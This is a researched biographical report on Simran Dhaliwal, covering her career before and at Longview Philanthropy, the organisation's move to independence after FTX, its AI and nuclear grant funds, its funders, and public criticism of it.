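# Simran Dhaliwal: Career and Roles at Longview Philanthropy

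## Who is Simran Dhaliwal, and what did she do before Longview?

Simran Dhaliwal is the CEO of Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises wealthy donors and makes grants to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018. Dhaliwal joined in 2019, after about two years as a mathematics teacher and four as an equity analyst at the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

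Longview's donors range from first-time givers to people who have given on a large scale for decades. Staff introduce them to experts, brief them on the risks and show them current grant opportunities and the reasoning for each. Donors can then make a grant that Longview recommends or pay into one of its funds. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, a donor guide from an organisation that promotes effective giving, adds that reports on the private funds go directly to donors rather than the public, so Longview can spend that money on confidential, risky or very large projects. For donors building a whole portfolio of gifts, the service includes initial analysis, teaching, residential summits, due diligence and an impact assessment. To protect its independence, Longview turns down money from companies with a direct commercial interest in its fields, including the leading AI developers,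 and from their founders and board members. Donors have no say over its grant evaluations or choice of focus areas.

Most public information about Dhaliwal's earlier life comes from two short texts. Longview Philanthropy's *Simran Dhaliwal*, the biography on its website, covers her degree, her work at Goldman Sachs and her interest in giving, with hardly any dates. The Org's *Simran Dhaliwal*, a profile on a website that publishes companies' organisation charts, supplies the dates and the teaching job. Its chronology deserves some caution, because it cites no sources and lists the titles of CEO, co-CEO and managing director at Longview as if she had held all of them since August 2019.

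### Oxford and teaching

According to The Org, Dhaliwal took her A-levels at Langley Grammar School. She then studied philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Oxford, where she went to a talk by Giving What We Can. Longview writes that the talk introduced her to the core idea of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and time.

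Oxford was an early centre of the movement. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the university, cofounded Giving What We Can and later the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, as he recounts in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Neither of Dhaliwal's biographies gives the date of her degree. If she went straight from a three-year course into teaching in 2012, she started at Oxford in 2009, the year Giving What We Can launched. At the time, the group focused on poverty in developing countries, and its pledge covered only that cause. The talk was therefore more likely about global poverty than about pandemics or AI, though neither biography describes it.

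The Org lists her as a mathematics teacher with Teach First from June 2012 to August 2014. Teach First is a British charity that recruits and trains graduates to teach in schools serving poorer communities, usually for two years, which fits these dates. Longview's biography goes from Oxford to Goldman Sachs without mentioning the job, so The Org is the only source for it.

### Equity research at Goldman Sachs

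Dhaliwal first worked at the bank as a summer intern in equity research. The Org dates the internship to August 2014, the month her teaching ended. She returned in June 2015 and stayed until May 2019, first as an associate and then as an analyst, if The Org lists the titles in chronological order. The profile has no entry for the months between the internship and her return.

She did "sell-side" research on European food retailers and online takeaway platforms, including the supermarket groups Tesco and Carrefour and the ordering service Just Eat. A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes recommendations on shares for investor clients such as pension funds and asset managers. The analyst studies a small group of companies in one industry, forecasts their sales and profits, estimates what the shares are worth, and rates them as a buy, a sell or something in between. A "buy-side"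 analyst works for a fund that invests based on its own research.

The Grocer, a British trade magazine, described one such piece of Goldman research on Dhaliwal's sector, without naming the analysts. The bank forecast that Tesco's scale and cost savings would help it keep taking customers from its large rivals. It also judged that German discount chains were putting less pressure on British supermarkets' profit margins, and it raised Morrisons from "sell" to "neutral". Tesco's shares rose 3% on the Tuesday, to 201p, and touched 206p the next day. Sainsbury's gained almost 5% even though Goldman kept its "sell" rating on the company, apparently because the bank's view of the whole industry influenced investors more than that rating did.

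According to Longview, Dhaliwal became a Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charterholder while at Goldman. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, awards the charter to people who pass three levels of exams and have several years of relevant work experience. The exams cover accounting, the valuation of shares and bonds, portfolio management and professional ethics. The Org also lists a qualification from the Chartered Institute for Securities & Investment, a British professional body, without naming it.

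### The 2018 stock-picking recognition

Dhaliwal worked at Goldman in a two-person team that was, in Longview's words, "recognized as the best sell-side stockpickers in London in 2018". The biography does not name her colleague or the source of the recognition.

One plausible candidate is the StarMine awards, which the financial-data company Thomson Reuters ran at the time. Newspapers described their winners in similar language. The Times' *Jefferies analyst is City's top stock-picker* (2017) reported on James Vane-Tempest, a healthcare analyst who had won the year before Dhaliwal's team received its recognition. The awards also ran in the right year, when Investec's *The Thomson Reuters Analyst Awards* (2018) announced that eight of the bank's analysts had come in the top three of their categories. But the only evidence for StarMine is the similar wording and the matching year, and neither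 Longview nor The Org mentions it.

According to City A.M.'s *Ex-UBS analyst Rosenberger is on top at the StarMine Analyst Awards* (2014), the StarMine judges compared the returns on an analyst's buy and sell recommendations with an industry benchmark, and gave separate prizes for accurate forecasts of company earnings. That year's winning stock-picker, Franklin Walding of Goldman Sachs, had recommended the fashion retailer Ted Baker, whose shares rose 107%, from 1,075.2p to 2,228.5p. If comparable shares had risen by 20% over the same period (a made-up figure), the recommendation would have beaten its benchmark by 87 percentage points, a difference called the "excess return". Vane-Tempest's excess return was 26.3% in 2017.

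Because of the benchmark, an analyst covering supermarkets earns little credit for rating every grocer a "buy" in a good year for grocers, and has to tell the better shares from the worse ones. For the American edition of the 2018 awards, Thomson Reuters (2018) judged stock-picking over the calendar year 2017. If the London edition used the same period and Dhaliwal's team did win there, the prize was for recommendations in force during 2017.

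Some other analyst rankings poll fund managers on whose research they value. A win there would be evidence of a good reputation with clients, rather than of recommended shares going up. Without the name of the award, it is hard to know what the team was best at. Even if it was a StarMine award, luck could explain a good deal of one year's results on a small group of companies, and a prize shared by two people does not show which of them made the recommendations.

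### Giving, the pledge and longtermism

Dhaliwal gave money away while she worked at Goldman. Longview's current page describes her as "donating to high-impact charities". An undated but otherwise almost identical biography from the Skoll Foundation, an American foundation that supports social entrepreneurs, instead uses the term "earning-to-give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the salary.

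The second phrase is a stronger claim. People in any job can donate, but earning to give means that donating is a reason for having the job. Read strictly, the Skoll wording implies that she moved from teaching to an investment bank as a way of acting on the idea she had met at Oxford. Longview's wording fits that account, but it also fits a career in finance that she chose for ordinary reasons and gave from generously. People in the movement also use the term loosely for anyone who donates a lot out of a high salary, so the phrase may not support the strict reading. Neither page gives the amount she donated, the share of her salary or the charities.

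Firmer, though still indirect, evidence suggests that she later made a formal commitment. Giving What We Can runs a pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income to what the philosopher Peter Singer, in *New Podcast Release*, calls "the most effective charities". In August 2022, *Simran Dhaliwal* (2022), Giving What We Can's page for a podcast interview with her, included the "bonus fun fact" that all of Longview's senior staff had signed the pledge. That includes Dhaliwal, who was co-CEO at the time, although the page does not single her out or say when she signed. Longview now writes that "many" of its senior staff have signed, but this describes a larger and different group and is no reason to think that she has withdrawn.

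Dhaliwal's written biographies do not explain how she came to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of future generations, is a key moral priority. A donor persuaded by evidence and reasoning can spend a lifetime paying for malaria nets, where researchers have run trials and counted the deaths averted. There are no such trials for money spent on preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and much of the expected benefit falls to people who do not exist yet. Longtermists also disagree about how much priority the future should get. Clearer Thinking's *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022), a podcast episode with MacAskill, opens with the question of whether the long-term future is the most important thing or one important thing among many. Dhaliwal's biographies do not include her view on this.

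Her arrival at Longview does not show when the change happened either. An older version of Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* describes the organisation's purpose as positively influencing the long-term future, but also records substantial grants in global health and development. Someone still mainly concerned with poverty could therefore have found relevant work there.

If she has given her own account in public, it is most likely in the 2022 interview she did with Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference. Giving What We Can released it as video and audio, with a list of chapters but no transcript. According to the summary, the interview covers "Simran's own journey to effective giving", which is the earlier part of the story. The chapter that introduces her lasts a little over two minutes and also explains what Longview does. She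 spends another two minutes on how she would pitch longtermism to a new audience, and a minute and a half on what she had changed her mind about in the previous year. Of these, the pitch comes closest to explaining what persuaded her of longtermism, though the argument she uses with newcomers may not be the one that persuaded her.

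## How did she become co-CEO and then sole CEO?

Dhaliwal was co-CEO of Longview by August 2022 and sole CEO by September 2023, possibly by October 2022. Her co-CEO, founder Natalie Cargill, then became president. Longview does not appear to have announced either change or given reasons, so these dates come from pages that mention someone's title in passing.

Companies House's *People for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)*, the official register entry for Longview's UK company, lists both women with their occupations. The wiki page on Longview at the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives their titles in 2025 and early 2026. Longview's own pages cover the rest of 2026, chiefly *About*, which includes the staff list, and *Natalie Cargill*, her profile. The dates below are when a title appears in a source, but the person may have taken it up earlier.

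| Date | Dhaliwal | Cargill | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Joins Longview, first title uncertain | Not given | The Org |
| 10 August 2022 | Co-CEO | Not given | Giving What We Can |
| 26 October 2022 or 21 September 2023 | CEO | President | Companies House |
| January 2025 | CEO | President and founder | Effective Altruism Forum |
| March 2026 | CEO | President and founder | Effective Altruism Forum |
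| June 2026 | Not given | Founder and president | Longview |
| September 2026 | Not given | Founder | Longview |
| November 2026 | CEO | Founder | Longview |

### Joint leadership with Cargill

Only The Org lists a third title, managing director, which appears after CEO and co-CEO. She was co-CEO before she was CEO, so the list probably runs from newest to oldest, which would make managing director the earliest of the three. She may have held that title from her first day or earned it later. She could have been promoted to co-CEO at any point in the three years before August 2022.

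According to Longview, Cargill was a barrister at Serjeants' Inn Chambers in London and worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council before founding the organisation. Neither woman's biography mentions any professional grantmaking before Longview.

There is no record of how the two divided the work as co-CEOs. In June 2026 Cargill's profile described her as working with philanthropists individually on their giving plans, while Dhaliwal's profile that August described her as coordinating research, grantmaking and advising. Cargill had also been a public face of the organisation, giving a TED talk on effective philanthropy in April 2023. The split may have been similar in 2022, but these profiles date from about four years later. Cargill was also not the only contact for donors, since by January 2025 the Forum page directed anyone considering a major donation to the CEO.

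According to the same page's edit history, Longview launched a nuclear security grantmaking programme in December 2021. By March 2022 it was advertising for one grantmaker to co-lead the programme and another to work on other existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Kit Harris, rather than either co-CEO, wrote the programme announcement that the page cited.

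In May 2022 the page listed three focus areas: existential risk reduction, institutions for future generations, and global priorities research, the academic study of which problems most deserve resources. By January 2025 the core areas were AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy, and global priorities research was among the additional areas. Dhaliwal became sole CEO between those dates, but the timing is not evidence that she made the change, and the page does not attribute it to her.

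### The 2022 interview

Dhaliwal's fullest known public statement is her interview with Luke Freeman, which dates from this period and runs for about 19 minutes. Without a transcript, this report relies on Giving What We Can's chapter list, which shows what they discussed and roughly for how long, but not what she thought.

After the introduction, they talked about how Longview runs events to turn longtermist ideas into action. Her pitch for longtermism is followed by three short chapters on what it is like to work with donors interested in the long-term future, how those donors found the ideas, and how Longview helps them prioritise causes. Prioritising causes is central to advising a donor, but they spent only 44 seconds on it.

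Freeman then asked what she had changed her mind about in the previous year, and about positive changes and "areas of concern" in effective altruism. The chapter on effective altruism lasts just over a minute. Giving What We Can released the interview three months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of money for the movement, went bankrupt, so her answer predates the scandal that shaped much of the later criticism of effective altruism.

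A little over two minutes of the interview are about the advantages small donors bring to philanthropy. The subject was timely because Longview opened the Emerging Challenges Fund, a public fund for donors of any size, the month the interview came out. The longest chapter, at three minutes and 42 seconds, is about plans for growing Longview. The next is about its media grantmaking, followed by closing thoughts.

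### Dating the change to sole CEO

Longview Inc. Ltd was incorporated on 26 October 2022, and Companies House lists Dhaliwal and Cargill as directors from that day. They were still the only directors in a June 2024 copy of the register, which gave Dhaliwal's occupation as CEO and Cargill's as president. This suggests that they were no longer co-CEOs by the time those occupations were recorded.

Companies House's *Filing history for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)* lists changes to both directors' details on 21 September 2023, so their stated occupations could date from then or from the original registration. It does not show which details changed. Both women gave the same business address, so an office move would explain two amendments on one day just as well as new job titles would.

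Dhaliwal went from co-CEO to sole CEO within about eleven weeks of the interview's release if the occupations date from the registration, or within just over 13 months if they date from the later filing. Freeman had filmed her at a conference some time before the release, so "co-CEO" may already have been out of date when Giving What We Can published the interview.

The directorship is separate from the job title. A UK company director has legal duties to the company, including responsibility for its accounts and filings, whatever their role in daily management. The new company probably had little activity at first. Longview was still operating inside another charity, Effective Ventures, and the new company filed micro-company accounts, the simplest kind, for the period to the end of 2023.

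The register also lists her month of birth as February 1991, so she was 18 in the autumn of 2009. That is the usual age for starting at Oxford, and her later move into teaching implies that she started that year.

### The Future Fund money

FTX filed for bankruptcy sixteen days after the company's registration. Longview had a direct interest in the outcome. According to the Forum page, as of July 2022 it had received $15 million from the Future Fund, an FTX-backed fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The same page lists $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

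The $15 million was for Longview's independent grantmaking on global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues. The Future Fund was experimenting with "regranting", in which a funder gives a budget to someone else, who finds the recipients. Its main trial used more than 100 individuals, most with far smaller budgets, and it used Longview to test the same approach with an organisation. By the end of June 2022 the Future Fund had made grants and investments of about $132 million, so Longview's share was roughly 11%. Dhaliwal was a co-CEO at about this time, but her part in obtaining or spending the money is not public.

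After the bankruptcy, FTX's new managers worked to recover money for its creditors. Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, reported that the company had asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement with the American arm of Effective Ventures. The British arm settled separately for £3.34 million. Together, the two charities paid $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*.

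It is uncertain how much of this was Longview's. If the whole $15 million had come through Effective Ventures, it would make up 56% of the total. The court papers apparently earmarked most of the American portion for Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism, another of the charity's projects. But Effective Ventures' statement has no breakdown by project, and it is unclear how much Longview had already passed on to grantees. Effective Ventures said that all the settlement money had either come from FTX or been set aside with the original donor's support, so people who gave to its projects afterwards would not be paying off the FTX estate.

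Effective Ventures also commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud, and this finding explicitly covered the leaders of its sponsored projects, including Dhaliwal. Effective Ventures published only a summary of the investigation, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, also investigated the British charity and concluded in May 2024 that its trustees had acted diligently and quickly to protect its funds after FTX collapsed.

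### Leaving Effective Ventures

Until February 2024, Longview was legally a project of Effective Ventures, which also housed 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, a charity receives a project's donations and provides its legal and administrative structure, so the people running the project do not have to set up their own charity.

Dhaliwal could lead Longview from day to day, but final legal authority over its British operations lay with the trustees of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), who were also responsible for about a dozen other projects. The trustees delegated daily operations to the charity's own chief executive and to the director of each project. They formalised this in a written scheme of delegation in early 2023, according to the charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

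Longview's day-to-day work continued through the FTX affair. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) lists closer advisory relationships with key donors, outreach through the media and private events, and better internal processes among Longview's activities that year. It attributes these to the organisation and does not mention Dhaliwal.

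In November 2023 the British trustees decided to turn all of their projects into independent organisations. Effective Ventures said the following month that the arrangement had helped projects to launch, but the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation much clearer. It expected the process to take one to two years. Longview had become independent by 1 February 2024, about four weeks before the course provider BlueDot Impact and seven months before Giving What We Can.

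Longview's UK company, which was more than a year old when the trustees made their decision, may have helped it leave early. Longview registered the company before the FTX bankruptcy, so the collapse cannot have been the reason. It may already have been planning to leave, or it may have wanted the company for some narrower purpose. Katie Hearsum, then Longview's head of operations, worked on the separation with colleagues. The trustees made the decision to release every project, and none of these documents attributes Longview's early exit to Dhaliwal.

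The accounts show that Longview's fund at Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) began its final year with £738,945, took in £625,019 and spent £1,356,964. The remaining £7,000 went towards running Wytham Abbey, the charity's retreat building, leaving the fund empty. These figures exclude anything the American charity held for Longview.

As an independent organization, Longview also needed its own money for salaries and other running costs. Open Philanthropy gave support in December 2023, shortly before the separation. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a further $15,162,840 for operating costs. The Future Fund's earlier grant of $15 million was for Longview to distribute to others.

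The legal structure took longer to settle. In April 2024 Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* described the UK company as a subsidiary of a new American charity, Longview Philanthropy USA Inc. A year later the same page described them as two separate organisations working towards common objectives. Dhaliwal was still on the UK board, now with three other people. Cargill had left it by then, sometime after June 2024, when she was still a director.

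### Cargill's title in 2026

Cargill remained president for at least a year after leaving the UK board. Her profile still listed her as "Founder & President" in June 2026. By 4 August Longview's staff page listed Hearsum as president, and by September Cargill's profile listed her only as founder. Longview had also removed the sentence about her work with individual philanthropists from the profile.

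If the website was up to date, Cargill handed the presidency to Hearsum between June and early August 2026. A profile can go uncorrected for months, so Cargill may have stepped down somewhat earlier. She may still advise donors informally. Hearsum joined as an operations analyst in July 2021, became chief operating officer in February 2024, and still oversees operations as president. Dhaliwal remained CEO throughout.

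## What is she responsible for now?

Dhaliwal coordinates Longview's research, grantmaking and advice to donors. Longview's description of her job gives no further detail, but its pages about staff, funds and services do. Longview has offered prospective AI donors an introductory call with her. It also lists her as a director of its UK company and as one of four managers of the Emerging Challenges Fund, which it decided to close in 2026.

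### The work she coordinates

Research at Longview largely means deciding where to look for projects to fund. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, staff look for neglected problems that they can make quick progress on and that would matter a great deal if solved. They then pick the sub-fields where extra money would help most. Before COVID-19, for example, they looked for projects on faster vaccine production. Longview has no separate research department, so this work presumably falls to the grantmakers, with support from a research and content manager on the advisory team.

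Grantmaking means finding, investigating and funding projects, or recommending them to donors. In the first stage of an investigation, staff ask what would happen without the grant, how competent the key people are, and how the project could fail or do harm. In the second stage, they settle the open questions, agree on a budget and write down concrete predictions. Longview recommends a grant if at least two members of the team think it exceptional. The donor then gets a written report that includes the best case against the grant. The published procedure does not require Dhaliwal's approval as CEO, though she could be one of the two team members who think a grant exceptional.

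Advising covers donor education, invitation-only gatherings of philanthropists and experts, and help choosing grants. Dhaliwal seems to do some of this herself, since one development officer supports "the Office of the CEO" with donor advising.

Longview's staff page for November 2026 shows who runs each part of the organisation. The numbers below include the person in charge.

| Head | Area | Staff |
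|---|---|---|
| Michael Aird | AI grants | 10 |
| Carl Robichaud | Nuclear weapons policy grants | 4 |
| Alysha Glenn | Donor relations, content and events | 9 |
| Katie Hearsum | Operations | 10 |

Dhaliwal and her chief of staff, Ruby Emerson, bring the total to 35, not counting Cargill, whom the page lists separately as founder. Biosecurity is one of Longview's three main concerns, but it has no programme or director of its own.

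On Aird's team, Ajay Karpur leads grantmaking on AI security, including preventing the theft of advanced systems, and Will Hodgkins leads on technical AI governance, including ways to verify how people use computing power. Robichaud led nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large American foundation, for more than a decade. With specialists at this level, Dhaliwal probably doesn't investigate most grants herself.

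Emerson, her chief of staff, supports her on strategy, grantmaking and operations. When Longview was preparing to hire for the post in December 2025, it expected the chief of staff to help the CEO with her hardest questions, including decisions about teams and relationships with donors. By then, coordination was difficult, with staff spread across eight time zones. One of Longview's leaders acknowledged that too many people were weighing in on some matters while too few were working on others, and that the leadership had not consistently sent everyone timely updates.

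Dhaliwal is CEO of Longview as a whole. Longview lists her on the board of the UK company, with Peter McIntyre, Richard Parr and Jona Glade, but not on the board of the separate American charity, whose members are Ben Millwood, Justin Rockefeller and Tyler Whitmer. She therefore has no vote on the board ultimately responsible for the American charity's money.

### Growth in staff and money

Longview grew from 24 staff in December 2025 to at least 35 by November 2026, meeting its target for the year. AI grantmaking grew fastest, from two people in early 2025 to six grantmakers by the end of that year. The AI programme now has ten staff, including its own chief of staff.

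Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. This includes both grants from its own funds and money that donors gave on its advice. Some of those donors would probably have given to similar causes anyway, particularly because Longview had begun working much more with people who already accepted the case for reducing these risks. The figure therefore measures how much money Longview influenced, and overstates how much new money it brought in.

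The total for 2026 may be far higher. Longview's website reportedly showed a running total, apparently for AI alone, of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. That would be an increase of $177 million in six months, nearly three times what Longview directed to all causes in 2025. Longview's grantmaking page had no such total in April 2026, so it does not confirm either number. Even if both are right, a few large gifts could explain the increase, so doubling it would be a risky way to estimate the full year.

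Dhaliwal was CEO throughout this growth and in that sense is responsible for the organisation's performance. These figures don't show how much of the money came through her own work with donors.

Longview's nuclear programme works partly through a consortium of funders. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview is a founding member of the consortium, which includes Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, and the foundation PAX sapiens. The first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and the promising proposals totalled more than $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. The funders gave 12 projects $5.44 million, about 8% of that sum. Robichaud and his colleague Matthew Gentzel manage Longview's own nuclear fund. Dhaliwal's role in the consortium is not public.

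### A donor with $100,000 for AI safety

The clearest example of Dhaliwal's work with donors is a service Longview introduced in 2025 for people who already understand the case for funding AI safety and want to give more than $100,000 a year to it. Longview's main clients are richer people who give over $1 million a year, may later give much more, and often need to be taught about the risks first.

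A donor using the newer service starts with an introductory call, which Longview offered with "Our CEO, Sim", one of its AI grantmakers, or both. They ask about the donor's interests and circumstances, such as country and industry, and go through the AI team's top recommendations. The donor can then give directly to a recommended project or to the Frontier AI Fund, a private fund for work on the risks and regulation of the most advanced AI systems. Longview chooses which projects the fund supports. Longview also offers talks and dinners for groups of interested donors, and had already held one for finance professionals and another for employees of a technology company.

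The argument for donating through Longview is that some good projects have funding gaps that the largest funders will not fill. Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding, with an estimated $400 million in grants in 2025. Longview lists three kinds of project with gaps: those that the biggest donors are unlikely to fund in full, those that need money from a particular kind of donor, and those that would benefit from having more donors. A group that advises a government might, for example, want most of its money to come from that country's citizens. An organisation that evaluates AI companies is easier to trust if it does not depend on one wealthy backer.

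Longview claims that these gaps can make an extra donation several times more valuable than money from existing donors. It made this claim in an appeal to donors and gave no calculation to support it. The reasoning is sound for a project that cannot take the larger funder's money. It is weaker for a project that the larger funder considered and chose not to fund fully, because that decision may have been sensible.

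The Frontier AI Fund had raised $8.6 million when Longview announced the new service. Between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, it raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. Recipients worked on research, engineering, communications, advocacy and "field-building" (training and recruiting people for a field). Longview sends the fund's first spending report only to potential donors of more than $100,000, so outsiders cannot check how well Longview chose the recipients.

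Longview names Dhaliwal as the contact for such donors. Another version of Longview's page for the fund names Aidan O'Gara, then an AI programme officer, and leaves out the dollar figures. O'Gara is not on the November 2026 staff page, so the version naming Dhaliwal is probably later. Longview now also has a dedicated AI donor adviser, Koji Flynn-Do, who may take some of the calls. Dhaliwal's documented role in the fund is to talk to donors, and there is no evidence that she chose any of the 18 recipients.

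### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview ran the Emerging Challenges Fund for donors with less money, having created it with Giving What We Can in August 2022. Dhaliwal was a listed manager along with Robichaud, Gentzel and Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist who makes AI grants. Longview has not published which of the four proposed or approved particular grants.

The fund had two tests beyond Longview's usual ones. A recipient needed a public explanation of how its work would reduce risk, clear enough to appeal to a wide range of donors. Longview also considered whether the recipient would gain from having many small backers, for instance because they helped show its independence from large funders and industry. Not all recipients met the second test.

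Longview reported in November 2025 that the fund had taken in $1.5 million that year from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each. The fund made six grants that year. Some went to policy work, including training people for government jobs and arranging discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Others paid for research on what AI systems can do, whether they could speed up the misuse of biology, and how rapid progress in AI might affect society.

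Longview was still inviting donations at that point. In 2026 it announced that the fund would close, and that the final round of grants would include only donations already in progress that arrived by 30 September. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 donors had contributed since 2022 and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million.

Longview's stated reason was that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, while its own comparative advantage is in advising major donors. The amounts support this, since the fund's income in 2025 was about 2.5% of the money Longview directed that year, and one donor at the $100,000 threshold gives as much as 145 average donors to the fund. But small donors lost a way to use Longview's research, and the recipients lost a source of money that was useful partly because it came from so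 many people. Longview pointed donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth.

The notice came from "the Longview Philanthropy team", which called the decision difficult. A CEO would normally have a large say in closing a fund she helped manage, but Dhaliwal's view of the closure is not public.

### Who pays Longview's costs

Longview does not charge donors for its services. Supporters cover its running costs, and the largest known supporter is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support* records four grants for operating costs, totaling about $4.02 million. Open Philanthropy's page for a much larger grant, made in October 2024, gives the amount as $15,162,840, but its list of all grants to Longview gives $15,961,273, about 5% more. The higher number may be a revision, since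 Open Philanthropy also updated the amount of the earlier support in August 2024.

By the higher figure, Open Philanthropy has given almost $20 million in general support. It has also funded specific projects, including $770,076 for AI policy development at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on Longview lists five people who help cover its operating costs: Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert. Other private donors and foundations also contribute.

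Free advice benefits donors because Longview earns no fee or commission when they give more, but it leaves Longview dependent on whoever pays the salaries. Coefficient Giving is a major source of that money. It is also the biggest funder in the field where Longview promises to find what the biggest funders have missed. Staff could be reluctant to recommend a project that Coefficient Giving has ruled out, or to criticise one that it supports. But Coefficient Giving has a reason to want independent advice from Longview, since bringing in other donors is of little use if they only copy its choices. The grant descriptions mention operating costs and give the funder no say over recommendations.

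Rockefeller's position is a smaller example of the same problem. He helps fund Longview and sits on the board of its American charity, so he oversees an organisation that partly relies on his money, though many charities have donors on their boards.

Longview refuses money from leading AI developers, which protects it from pressure by companies whose products its grantees may want to regulate. This does not reduce its reliance on Coefficient Giving.

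### Criticism of Longview and its funds

The most specific public criticism concerns the Digital Sentience Fund, a private Longview fund that supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences and how people should treat them. In a November 2025 comment on Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed the Frontier AI Fund because he expected it to back charities that would make good use of extra money, but he did not endorse the Digital Sentience Fund. He held this view weakly and said he had not looked closely at that fund.

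Stein-Perlman objected because he wanted grantmakers to start with the outcomes that matter most, such as preventing an AI takeover or making the distant future go well if there is no takeover, and work backwards to what needs funding now. He expected the fund to support a mix of research and unfocused recruitment instead.

Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, replied that he too wanted a good long-term future, within the limits of a fund concerned with the wellbeing of AIs. But he said the field still has very few of the researchers, engineers and lawyers the work would need. He argued that a funder can recruit lawyers rather than computer scientists and suggest topics to them, but has little control over what they later work on. About half of the fund's recent money had gone to field-building and 40% to research. He most wanted to expand work with AI companies and work on the place of AI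 minds in society.

Stein-Perlman was "somewhat glad to hear this" but still thought the field-building had roughly no value, because most recruits would work on near-term questions such as whether today's systems are conscious. Another commenter, Derek Shiller, replied that research on near-term systems earns a community the reputation it will need when societies decide which digital minds to create. Stein-Perlman conceded that better grants might not exist, and that he knew of none Freitas-Groff was missing. The disagreement was therefore mostly about the field's prospects and less about how Longview had picked its grants, and nobody in the exchange mentioned Dhaliwal.

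The Stanford Review, a student publication, ran a more hostile article in October 2026. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleged that effective altruists had coordinated a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown of AI development. Longview's connection to the story is Page Hedley, a director there from 2024 to 2025. Hedley later became a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, one of two nonprofits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees calling for a slowdown.

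The article adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, more than the $15 million on record as of July 2022. Neither the funding nor Hedley's job at Longview is good evidence that Longview took part in a campaign. The money came before FTX's bankruptcy in 2022, well before Hedley worked at Longview, and Hedley's job ended the year before the letter appeared. The passage on Longview does not accuse Dhaliwal of anything, and Longview does not appear to have replied publicly.
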